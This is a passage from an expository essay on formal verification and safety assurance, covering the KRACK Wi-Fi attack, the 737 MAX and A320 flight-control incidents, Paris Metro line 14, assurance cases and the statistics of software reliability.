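2. The phone replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now calculate the same session key from the two numbers and a secret based on the Wi-Fi password.
3. The router confirms. The phone installs the key, meaning that it starts to use it, and sets a message counter to 0.
4. The phone acknowledges this, and the router installs the key too.

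In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the KRACK attack. An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message, so the router gets no reply to its third and sends it again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to 0.

The reset is dangerous because the phone encrypts each message with a stream of bits calculated from the key and the counter. A 1 in the stream flips the corresponding bit of the message, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. If the stream is 1011, the message 0110 becomes 1101. After the reset the phone uses 1011 again, and a second message, 0011, becomes 1000. An eavesdropper who can guess the first message, perhaps because many messages begin the same way, can compare 0110 with 1101 to recover the stream and then decode the second message.

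The proofs had established that the session key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner, and both statements remain true during the attack. As *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains, the proofs did not model when a device should install the key, so they did not rule out installing it twice. The problem was worse on some Android phones, which cleared the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, and then installed an all-zero key the second time.

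A more detailed proof would have caught the main attack, KRACK. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built a model that includes lost messages, the phone's sleep mode and an attacker who can exploit a repeated counter. When they left out the later corrections to the protocol, their proof tool found KRACK. They then proved that some of the corrections are enough to stop it and a larger class of attacks.

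The events between the attack and this proof are a strong argument for proving repairs as well. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a correction in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. Both rested on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found attacks that bypassed both. Still, Cremers and colleagues knew what to include in their model because someone had already broken the protocol. In 2005, researchers would have had to pick out the dangerous details from a standard that now has more than 3,000 pages.

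### Software that followed faulty requirements

Boeing's errors came earlier, when engineers decided what the software should do. The engines of the 737 MAX are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which makes the controls feel too light when the nose is high. To correct this, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which turns the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

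MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could then turn the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots reversed the movement with their trim switches, MCAS started again after five seconds if the sensor still showed too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

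On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The software followed its specification, so a proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to Boeing's assumption that a crew would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. Boeing therefore classified the failure as "major", the category that corresponds to level C in aviation's software standard. According to the committee's final report of October 2019, this classification exempted Boeing from the stricter analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic failures and allowed it to rely on a single sensor.

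Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the sensor fault that caused it. A faulty sensor also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews in the accidents had much more to deal with than the test pilots. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. American and French investigators disagreed with them about why the sensor had failed and how much the crew's actions mattered, but not about the role of MCAS.

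One part of the software did depart from its requirements. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the delivered software gave this warning only on aircraft with an optional display. Formally comparing the two tiers of requirements could have exposed the mismatch.

Formal verification would not have exposed the main error behind MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that could push the nose down. An attempt to prove that no single sensor fault can push the nose down repeatedly would have failed, but Boeing's engineers already knew that MCAS used one sensor and had judged this acceptable. Their mistake was about how pilots behave in a cockpit full of alarms, which they could only have discovered by observing pilots. In the version that US regulators approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack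 becomes too high.

Proof might have helped more with Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean in 2008, injuring more than 100 people. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, a page by Belgium's solar research centre, summarises what Australian investigators found. One of the three units that supply air data sent false spikes in its readings of the airflow angle. The flight-control computers were designed to ignore a spike for 1.2 seconds, but if another came just as that time ran out, they treated it as a real reading and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall.

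Here too the software followed its design. Engineers who build a system with three data units usually want it to tolerate any fault in one of them, and they can state this requirement precisely. A model checker that allowed one unit to send any values at any time should have found the two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, even without a model of how pilots behave.

### A changed bit in a flight-control computer

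On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air when its nose dropped for four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The US investigators' preliminary account, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), lists 22 minor injuries.

Airbus suspected that radiation had corrupted data in one of the elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. A fast particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory. For example, a program might store an elevator command of 0.2 degrees as the number 2. If a particle flips the bit worth 256, the number becomes 258 and the command becomes 25.8 degrees.

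All the proofs described so far assume that memory keeps what the program stored there. Relying on this assumption can make a system less safe. For example, an analyser such as Astrée might prove that the command never exceeds 100, and a programmer might then delete a later check of that limit as unnecessary. The analysis would be correct, but the deleted check would have caught the flipped bit.

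On 28 November 2025 Airbus told airlines to change the software before the next flight. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made this compulsory the same day, and the FAA issued a matching order. According to EASA's directive, the elevator could in the worst case move by itself far enough to overload the airframe. SIDC puts the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000, of which fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December.

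The remedy shows that software contributed to the fault. In its notice to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus reported the vulnerability in only one software version, L104, on one type of computer. Earlier versions on the same computer were unaffected, so most airlines went back to the previous one, L103+. Radiation may have changed the bit, but the older software evidently handled such changes better. Neither the notice nor the directives explain how L104 differed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and allows suitable later versions.

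The explanation remains unsettled. According to SIDC, Airbus simulated many scenarios with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than the solar radiation Airbus blamed, because no solar particle storm was in progress that day. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, uses preliminary American data and places the event "likely" during a switchover from one ELAC to the other. Passengers have since sued JetBlue and Airbus, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The American investigators have named only "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and their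 preliminary report left the investigation open.

If the switchover was to blame, it was an ordinary design error in switching logic, which model checking handles well. If a flipped bit was to blame, a proof could have helped only if it allowed for bit flips, for example by showing that the elevator stays within safe limits even if any one stored bit changes at any moment. Such a proof is possible for a small program, but it has to consider every bit at every step.

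Designers have good reason to account for such faults. During a solar storm two weeks after the incident, experts estimated up to 60 errors per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte would have an error about every 17 hours. SIDC reports that radiation at cruising altitude was nearly ten times its normal level during the storm. If the error rate is proportional to radiation, the same computer would have about one error per week of flying under normal conditions. Airlines operate thousands of A320s, so such errors would be frequent across the fleet.

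### Paris Metro line 14

Verified systems have also had long successes. Supporters of formal verification most often cite line 14 of the Paris Metro, which has run without drivers since October 1998. Using the B method, its engineers started with an abstract description of what the safety software must do and refined it in steps until a tool could translate it into the programming language Ada. For each refinement step, the tool also produced statements to prove.

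*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) describes railway safety software with 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada. Nobody found a bug in testing or in service after the proofs were complete, and the safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. In a discussion of cost on a system-safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* gives 27,800 statements to prove. The tool proved almost 92 per cent of them automatically, and people guided it through the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months. The proofs covered only the safety functions, so faults elsewhere can still delay a train.

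Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the method. CLEARSY, which sells the B tool, wrote in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the software developed with B was still keeping the extended line safe. The operator, RATP, depends less on the method's reputation, and its head of reliability and safety gave a similarly favourable account. But Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017) puts the Ada code at 150,000 lines instead of 86,000, so even the size of the program is uncertain. The main claim is believable because a dangerous fault on a busy metro line would be hard to hide for decades, but small errors that never caused trouble could easily have gone unnoticed.

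### Why the record lacks a fair comparison

Nobody built line 14's software a second time by ordinary methods, so we don't know how many faults that version would have had. A project that can pay for proofs can usually also pay for experienced engineers and thorough testing, which may be why the software was reliable. Conventional software can have an equally clean record. Moy and Ledinot reported that nobody had attributed a death to airborne software failing to implement its requirements, and most airborne software at the time had been tested rather than proved.

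Bug counts do not show whether verified systems are more reliable either, because the number of bugs found depends on how hard people look. Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems and also examined 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified ones. Twelve of the reports concerned protocol bugs, while the verified systems had no known protocol bugs. The researchers declined to compare the totals because the unverified systems were mature products with many more features and users. Jones (2017) argued in a mailing-list discussion of the study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that verified systems should instead be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources.

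Comparing the proved and unproved parts of a single system removes some of these differences, because the same team wrote both parts and the same people searched them for bugs. In the three distributed systems, the bugs were concentrated in interface components, typically a few hundred lines long, while the proved protocols had none. Earlier random testing of CompCert showed the same pattern. Proof may not explain the whole difference, because developers probably take more care over code they intend to prove. Each of the three teams had also written its own interface code from scratch, so no one else had used it and exposed its faults.

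A proof may cover only a small part of a system. Protocol bugs made up about 2 per cent of the 555 reports, while storage and management tools accounted for 70 per cent. Proving only the protocol correct would have left most of the reported bugs in place, although a protocol bug can be unusually harmful because it may corrupt every copy of the data.

The most direct evidence comes from projects that added proof to existing software. Before line 14, RATP had developed SACEM, a train protection system of more than 60,000 lines of code for a busy suburban line. Concern about its safety led engineers to write a formal model of the finished program. According to Bonvoisin, they found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989. The seL4 proof uncovered 144 bugs in code that people were already using. Earlier work had missed these errors in both cases,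 but answering Jones would require spending the same money on further testing of the same program and counting the errors it found.

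## How does a proof become an argument that a system is safe?

A proof that the 737 MAX software met its specification would not have prevented either crash. To rely on a proof, people also need good reasons to believe the assumptions that connect it to a safe flight. An assurance case sets out those reasons as a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence is enough.

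Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces explicit safety arguments to British nuclear engineers in the late 1970s. They were writing safety documents for an American reactor design whose shutdown system used computers, and their usual narrative style gave them no good way to include the computers.

### An assurance case for one function

Take an invented flight-control function that limits how far the elevator can turn. (The elevator is the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose.) The load on the tail grows with the elevator's angle and with the square of the airspeed, so an angle that is harmless on landing could break the tail at cruising speed. The function receives the angle the pilot asks for and the airspeed v in knots. Its limit is

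L(v) = 20° if v ≤ 200, and 20° × (200/v)² if v > 200.

At 400 knots the limit is 5 degrees, which loads the tail as much as 20 degrees does at 200 knots. The specification requires the function to return the angle the pilot asks for if it is within the limit, and otherwise to return the largest permitted angle in the same direction.

The main claim is that this function prevents the elevator from overloading the tail and still leaves the pilot enough control. Seven smaller claims support it. The last column gives a defeater for each, meaning a reason to doubt it:

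| Claim | Evidence | Who can judge it | A defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the elevator stays within the limit and otherwise follows the pilot, the aircraft is safe from this danger. | Structural tests, flight tests, pilots in a simulator | Structural engineers, test pilots | Pulling out of a dive at 400 knots may take more than 5 degrees. |
| 2. The formal specification captures this requirement. | Independent comparison of the formulas with the English text | Someone who knows both flight control and the notation | The two texts mean different things by "airspeed". |
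| 3. The C source meets the specification. | Machine-checked proof | The proof checker, and a verification engineer for the assumptions | The proof treats numbers as exact, but the computer rounds them. |
| 4. The binary does only what the source allows. | CompCert's theorem, and a comparison of the binary with the assembly code | The proof checker, and a compiler specialist for the unproved parts | The source reads outside an array, so the theorem does not apply. |
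| 5. The computer runs the binary as the model describes. | Tests on the aircraft's computer, the chip maker's list of known faults | Hardware engineers | Radiation flips a bit in the stored angle. |
| 6. The conditions that the proof assumes hold in flight. | Failure analysis of the sensors, limits on running time | Avionics and safety engineers | An iced-up sensor reports 100 knots at 400. |
| 7. The program in the aircraft is the one that engineers verified. | Build records, a digital fingerprint of the installed file | Quality inspectors, maintenance staff | A mechanic installs an earlier version. |

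The second defeater, a confusion between two kinds of airspeed, is easy to miss. Sensors derive "indicated" airspeed from air pressure. In thin air, it is lower than the aircraft's true airspeed, and the tail bears less load at a given true airspeed. At 30,000 feet, an aircraft with a true airspeed of 400 knots has an indicated airspeed of roughly 250. If the structural engineers meant indicated airspeed and the specification uses true airspeed, the function limits the elevator to 5 degrees even though the tail could bear nearly 13. The proof would still succeed, but the pilot would lose more than half of the available control.

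The team has to answer every defeater. A run of Astrée without alarms would rule out the array error, and comparing several airspeed sensors would catch most iced-up ones. But if test pilots confirm the first defeater, the requirement is wrong, and the team has to change it and repeat the proof.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. The London company Adelard developed claims-argument-evidence notation (CAE), which has the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and boxes between them for the reasons each claim follows from what is below it. The University of York's goal structuring notation (GSN) has much the same layout but uses the names goals, strategies and solutions, and adds boxes for context and assumptions. Rushby criticises both for leaving some meanings vague. In GSN, for instance, an author may leave out a strategy that seems obvious, and readers may then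 fill the gap differently.

### Which steps are deductive

Rushby divides an argument into two kinds of step. A reasoning step derives a claim from other claims, and he wants it to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if those claims are. An evidential step derives a claim from evidence such as tests or reviews. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so reviewers judge whether it is strong enough to treat the claim as a fact.

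The reasoning step for the elevator begins with the verified binary, which is installed in the aircraft (claim 7) and runs on its computer as modelled (claim 5). The binary does only what the source allows (claim 4), and the source meets the specification (claim 3) under conditions that hold in flight (claim 6). Every angle the function returns therefore obeys the specification. The specification captures the requirement (claim 2), and meeting the requirement makes the aircraft safe from this danger (claim 1).

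This argument has a gap, because the proof is about the angle that the function returns and the main claim is about the elevator itself. If a hydraulic valve sticks and the elevator turns further than the computer commanded, the tail can break even if all seven claims are true. The argument needs an eighth claim, that the elevator moves to the angle the function returns, supported by tests of the hydraulics.

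Many people who write assurance cases accept steps in which the smaller claims merely suggest the larger one. Rushby objects that such a step always lacks some premise. If the writers know what it is, they should add it, and if they don't, they can't tell how much doubt its absence leaves. They are then tempted to add more supporting material, which makes the argument longer without supplying the missing premise. A deductive step gives reviewers the definite task of looking for a situation, such as the stuck valve, in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

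Some philosophers would reply that no list of premises is ever complete. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature unless something rigid encloses it, or someone is hammering one end flat, or any number of other conditions hold. Rushby accepts that unknown conditions may remain but still wants authors to commit to a definite statement, because reviewers will examine it more critically. However, anyone can make a step deductive by adding the premise "nothing else can move the elevator", and all the doubt about the step then becomes doubt about that premise. Rushby's rule therefore helps only if reviewers are as strict about such premises as about the logic.

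A proof enters the case as evidence. Rushby compares it to a calculation of the airflow over a wing, whose individual steps nobody would copy into the argument. Reviewers instead need to know why the proved formula has the meaning assigned to it in the case, why the model matches the real program, and why they should trust the tools. So although the proofs behind claims 3 and 4 are entirely deductive, accepting either claim still takes judgement. The other claims depend on judgement from the start.

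People are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what they already believe. Rushby therefore recommends a deliberate search for defeaters, preferably by outsiders, much as safety engineers search a design for hazards. Suppose a team offers tests as evidence that a program meets its requirements, and a reviewer objects that the program might fail only in runs longer than any test. The team could supply a proof, or a sound analysis if the worry is about run-time errors. It could also argue that the program keeps no data from one cycle to the next, so long runs are no different from short ones. That argument would work for the elevator function, which uses only the current angle and airspeed.

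### Assurance 2.0

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, developed these ideas into a method, which they presented in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Authors build an argument from only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "safe" with a limit on the load.
- Substitution carries a claim over from one thing to an equivalent one, as from the source code to the binary.
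- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation derives a claim from others by computing or proving it.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence.

Each kind has conditions that the author must show are met. These conditions matter most for decomposition because, as Rushby points out, showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe.

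A finished case must be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers have looked hard for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and found none that would overturn the conclusion. The case records the defeaters they considered and the answers to them, so that later readers can see what reviewers have already challenged. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives in the method: positive, for building the argument; negative, for challenging it; and residual, for dealing with the doubts that remain.

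Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0 so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026), Bloomfield and Rushby add a way to calculate numerical confidence, but logic and the search for defeaters remain their main tests. Other work automates parts of the process. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a logic program to analyse what a case means, and the DARPA project Clarissa produced a tool that assembles cases from general arguments that experts have already approved.

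### The argument inside DO-178C

DO-178C does little to explain how each piece of evidence it requires contributes to safety, so anyone who wants to use an alternative method has to work out what the usual one was for. The standard now mentions an assurance case as one way to justify the alternative.

Michael Holloway of NASA reconstructs the missing argument in *Explicate '78* (2015), part of a project that NASA and the FAA began in 2012. He separates the primary argument from a confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the primary one. The overall strategy is to show that the executable code is correct with respect to the system requirements. In terms of the elevator example, the standard's argument assumes claim 1 and begins at claim 2.

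Rushby tried the same on a small part of the standard, the review of high-level requirements. The review appears intended to show that these requirements correctly represent those of the system. Two of its seven objectives mostly establish this, by showing that the developers left nothing out and added nothing extra. The other five puzzled him at first. He reads some of them, such as the objective that people must be able to verify each requirement, as ways to increase confidence in the first two.

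An explicit argument also helps explain how the standard can ask less of less critical software. If developers dropped claim 5 from the elevator case, the conclusion would no longer follow, but they could accept weaker evidence for that claim, such as fewer hardware tests. They could also restructure the argument, as Holloway's reconstruction suggests DO-178C does between levels C and D. At level D, developers no longer need low-level requirements and argue directly from the high-level requirements to the source code.

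Rushby still sees strong arguments for standards. A large committee has argued over DO-178C and hundreds of projects have tried it out, whereas an assurance case written for one aircraft may have no readers besides its developers and the certifying authority. He doubts that so few reviewers can overcome confirmation bias. As a compromise, he suggests turning standards into assurance case templates that many experts would examine and each project would adapt.

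Accident figures do not show which approach is better. Britain had 561 boiler explosions from 1866 to 1875 but only 317 from 1886 to 1895, although pressures had risen, according to an 1899 assessment of its boiler laws that Rushby cites. He also reports that offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade after the oil industry adopted safety cases. Both are before-and-after comparisons in industries where much else changed.

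### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet in 2004 and 2005. The official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

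The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights that the review called the case "archaeological". The team dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when it should have been looking for gaps.

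Haddon-Cave (2017) later said in a speech that military safety cases in general were long and obscure, lacked input from the people who operated the aircraft, and ended up as "shelf-ware". He also said that auditors checked only the process. He wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", and Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles for them, including that they should be succinct and home-grown.

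Critics of safety cases, such as the MIT Energy Initiative in *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, use the review to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and do little to make it so. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends safety cases against similar criticism by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. He points out that the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people, concluded that prescriptive rules alone would not have been enough.

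The safety-case community has also offered some self-criticism. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, concentrates on topics where the group's members see weaknesses or poor practice. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a paper from the University of York, examines which research methods could show whether safety cases work.

Rushby treats the Nimrod case as malpractice and assumes from then on that authors disclose the hazards they know about. He sets the case aside too quickly, because the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" is an extreme form of the confirmation bias he worries about elsewhere. But the review doesn't support prescriptive standards either, since a team convinced that its aircraft is safe can fill in a checklist as thoughtlessly as it writes an argument. The lesson is to begin by asking how the aircraft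 could fail. For the elevator, that means asking test pilots to find a manoeuvre that needs more than 5 degrees before anyone collects documents supporting the limit.

### When the case is too long for one reader

Real assurance cases are far larger than the elevator example, and Rushby says nobody can take in a whole one. This is another reason he insists on deductive steps, which reviewers can check separately. Someone still has to check that each important term, such as "airspeed", means the same thing in every step that uses it.

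Automation can reduce how much reviewers have to read. With the Clarissa tool, reviewers study the general arguments and whether they apply, and the software assembles them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) goes further and uses language models to review cases written in GSN. Bloomfield, who worked on Clarissa, warns in *Understanding* (2026) that such tools may produce better documents but leave people understanding less. A general argument may be as hard to understand as the case it replaces. Reviewers who receive a finished argument may also miss the discussions in which people discover problems.

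People also tend to think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. Bloomfield therefore proposes that everyone responsible for a decision write a personal statement of what they understand, why that is enough and which doubts remain. Organisers could test reviewers by giving them a plausible argument with a hidden flaw, or by asking them to defend the case without the software. This is a good idea because it checks the readers as well as the document, but Bloomfield describes it as preliminary and still in need of trials.

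*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that people may have to read only a little of a safety case when a program checks the proofs. In their system, Accord, language models write a contract for each function in a C library and prove in Rocq that the code meets it. People judge whether the contracts express what the library's users need.

A small library for lists shows why this judgement matters. One function adds a value to a list, and another counts the values. The count is a 32-bit integer, so the counting function requires that the list have no more than 2^31 − 1 values. Here are two possible contracts for the adding function:

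- Weak: afterwards, the memory contains some list.
- Strong: afterwards, the memory contains the new value followed by the old list.

The same code satisfies both contracts, and Rocq accepts a proof of either. Suppose a program creates a list, adds 1, adds 2, removes 1 and counts what is left. The weak contract doesn't specify the list's length after the first addition, so nobody can prove that the list is short enough to count. The strong contract, with a similar one for removal, gives the length after every call. Only the strong contracts make that proof possible, although every function has a valid proof in both versions.

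Accord also writes a protocol to expose such gaps. The protocol describes which calls may follow one another and what each must provide for the next, and Rocq checks that the contracts support the protocol. A protocol that forbade every call would be safe but useless, so Accord must also prove that at least one sequence of calls uses every function. People then compare the contracts and the protocol with the requirements. This comparison corresponds to claim 2 in the elevator case.

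Li and colleagues applied Accord to seven programs with 259 functions and 6,626 lines of C, including industrial cryptography. They proved memory safety for all seven, meaning no invalid memory access under the stated conditions. For two, they also proved that the results are correct. The contracts, proofs and supporting code came to 500,617 lines of Rocq. Human review took an estimated 25.65 hours in total, with individual programs ranging from about ten minutes for the list library to eight hours for a digital signature scheme. Reading all the Rocq in that time would have meant reading more than five lines a second.

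Review uncovered an error in another signature scheme, which was not among the seven programs. Accord had written a contract that required users to choose an algorithm before they supplied random data. A reviewer examined this restriction and found that the code also accepted the opposite order. If a user supplied an empty block of data and then chose an algorithm that needs 16 bytes, the program would read past the end of the block. The contract excluded this sequence, so a proof could have succeeded with the error still in the code. The library's developers have since corrected the error.

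The reviewers were engineers and doctoral students with varying experience of verification, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews can miss omissions and unjustified restrictions. Accord's guarantee covers only programs that call the library as the protocol allows. An aircraft maker that used the library would have to show separately that its own software calls it correctly.

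## How much confidence does a proof justify?

Someone who has a proof and a well-argued assurance case still has to judge how likely the system is to fail. For airliners, under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure, such as one that destroys the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability on the order of 10^−9, or one in a billion, per flight hour.

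The target applies to each possible catastrophic failure, so the risk for the whole aircraft is higher. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is less than one accident in 10 million hours from all the aircraft's systems together. Dividing that risk among about 100 possible catastrophic failures leaves one in a billion hours for each. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that, at that rate, a given catastrophic failure has about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years.

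Software has no such number of its own. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process instead, such as level A of DO-178C. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as defect detection rates, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless think it unreasonable to exempt software. If a program can cause a catastrophe, nobody can tell whether the aircraft meets its target without knowing how likely the program is to do so.

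### Half a million years of testing

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with rate λ would have only a 1 per cent chance of achieving it. For any level of confidence c, this gives

e^(−λt) = 1 − c, or t = −ln(1 − c) / λ.

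With c = 0.99, −ln(1 − c) is about 4.6. A rate of 10^−9 therefore requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough:

| Rate to be shown, per hour | One copy | 100 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 53 years | 6 months |
| 10^−7 | 5,250 years | 53 years |
| 10^−9 | 525,000 years | 5,250 years |

The first row is roughly the least demanding target that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets for critical functions in continuous use. Testing can realistically show that software meets this target.

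Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, and examine two shortcuts. One is to correct each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs cut the share of inputs on which a program failed from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

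The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately, run all three versions, and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

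Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The software's chance of running for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so its chance of running for another t₀ hours is only one half. Anyone who wants much more confidence than that must have good reasons for it before the test begins.

### A probability that there is no fault

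A proof can provide such reasons. A program without any dangerous fault will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a program is faultless, but an assessor can give it a probability. For any one use of the program,

P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × P(faulty).

A "fault" here is anything in the finished product that could break a safety requirement, including an error in the specification or the compiler. The MCAS software would have counted as faulty even if someone had proved that its code met its specification. A proof therefore lowers P(faulty) but cannot make it zero.

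Suppose a program has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a fault, and would fail in 1 of 10,000 uses if it did. Its chance of failing in a single use is then 1 in 100,000. Its chance of ever failing is at most 10 per cent, however long it is used, because it cannot fail without a fault. If every program instead had a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about 63 per cent would fail at least once in 100,000 uses.

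Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that 90 per cent confidence that software has no catastrophic faults could satisfy one wording of the aviation rule, under which nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the life of an aircraft type. They doubt that the public would accept this if the remaining 10 per cent chance of such faults might mean one crash in every hundred flights.

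The remaining doubt can easily outweigh everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study what can safely follow from an expert's partial confidence. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a program fails in at most 1 of 10,000 uses, but can say nothing about the other 1 per cent. In the worst case, the program then fails every time, so the overall chance of failure is

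0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 in 99. The 1 per cent doubt contributes about a hundred times as much as the failure rate. Experience can reduce it, because a program that failed every time would soon have been found out.

### The worst case after a clean record

Strigini and Povyakalo combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that, before a program enters service, the probability that it has no fault is 0.9. It then runs for n hours without failing. How likely is it to run for another n hours in the same conditions without failing?

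Let x be the chance that a faulty version would survive n hours. Nobody knows x. A clean record can come about because the program is faultless, with probability 0.9, or because it is faulty but lucky, with probability 0.1x. A faulty program survives both periods with probability x². The chance of surviving the second period, given a clean first one, is therefore

R(x) = (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x) = (9 + x²) / (9 + x).

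| x, chance that a faulty version survives n hours | R, chance of no failure in the next n hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 98.0% |
| 0.487 | 97.4% |
| 0.75 | 98.1% |
| 1 | 100% |

If x is close to 0, the fault shows itself so often that a clean record almost rules it out. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably do no harm in the next n hours either. The worst value lies between them, where the slope of R is zero:

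2x(9 + x) − (9 + x²) = 0, which simplifies to x² + 18x − 9 = 0.

The positive solution is x = √90 − 9, or about 0.487, which gives R of about 0.974. So the chance of no failure is at least 97.4 per cent, whatever the value of x. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion could claim only 50 per cent.

The worst case is a single value of x. Believing that several values are possible cannot lower the result, because the denominator depends on the average of x and the numerator on the average of x², which is never less than the square of the average.

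For a fleet that has flown 10 million hours without a failure, the calculation gives at most a 2.6 per cent chance of failure in the next 10 million. That averages 2.6 in a billion per hour, which is close to the aviation target, but a new aircraft has no such record. The bound also weakens for longer predictions. It rises to 7.3 per cent for a future ten times as long as the past, and to 10 per cent for an unlimited future, where the record adds nothing to the initial probability of 0.9. If the initial probability is 0.5, the bound is 17.2 per cent even for a future only as long as the past.

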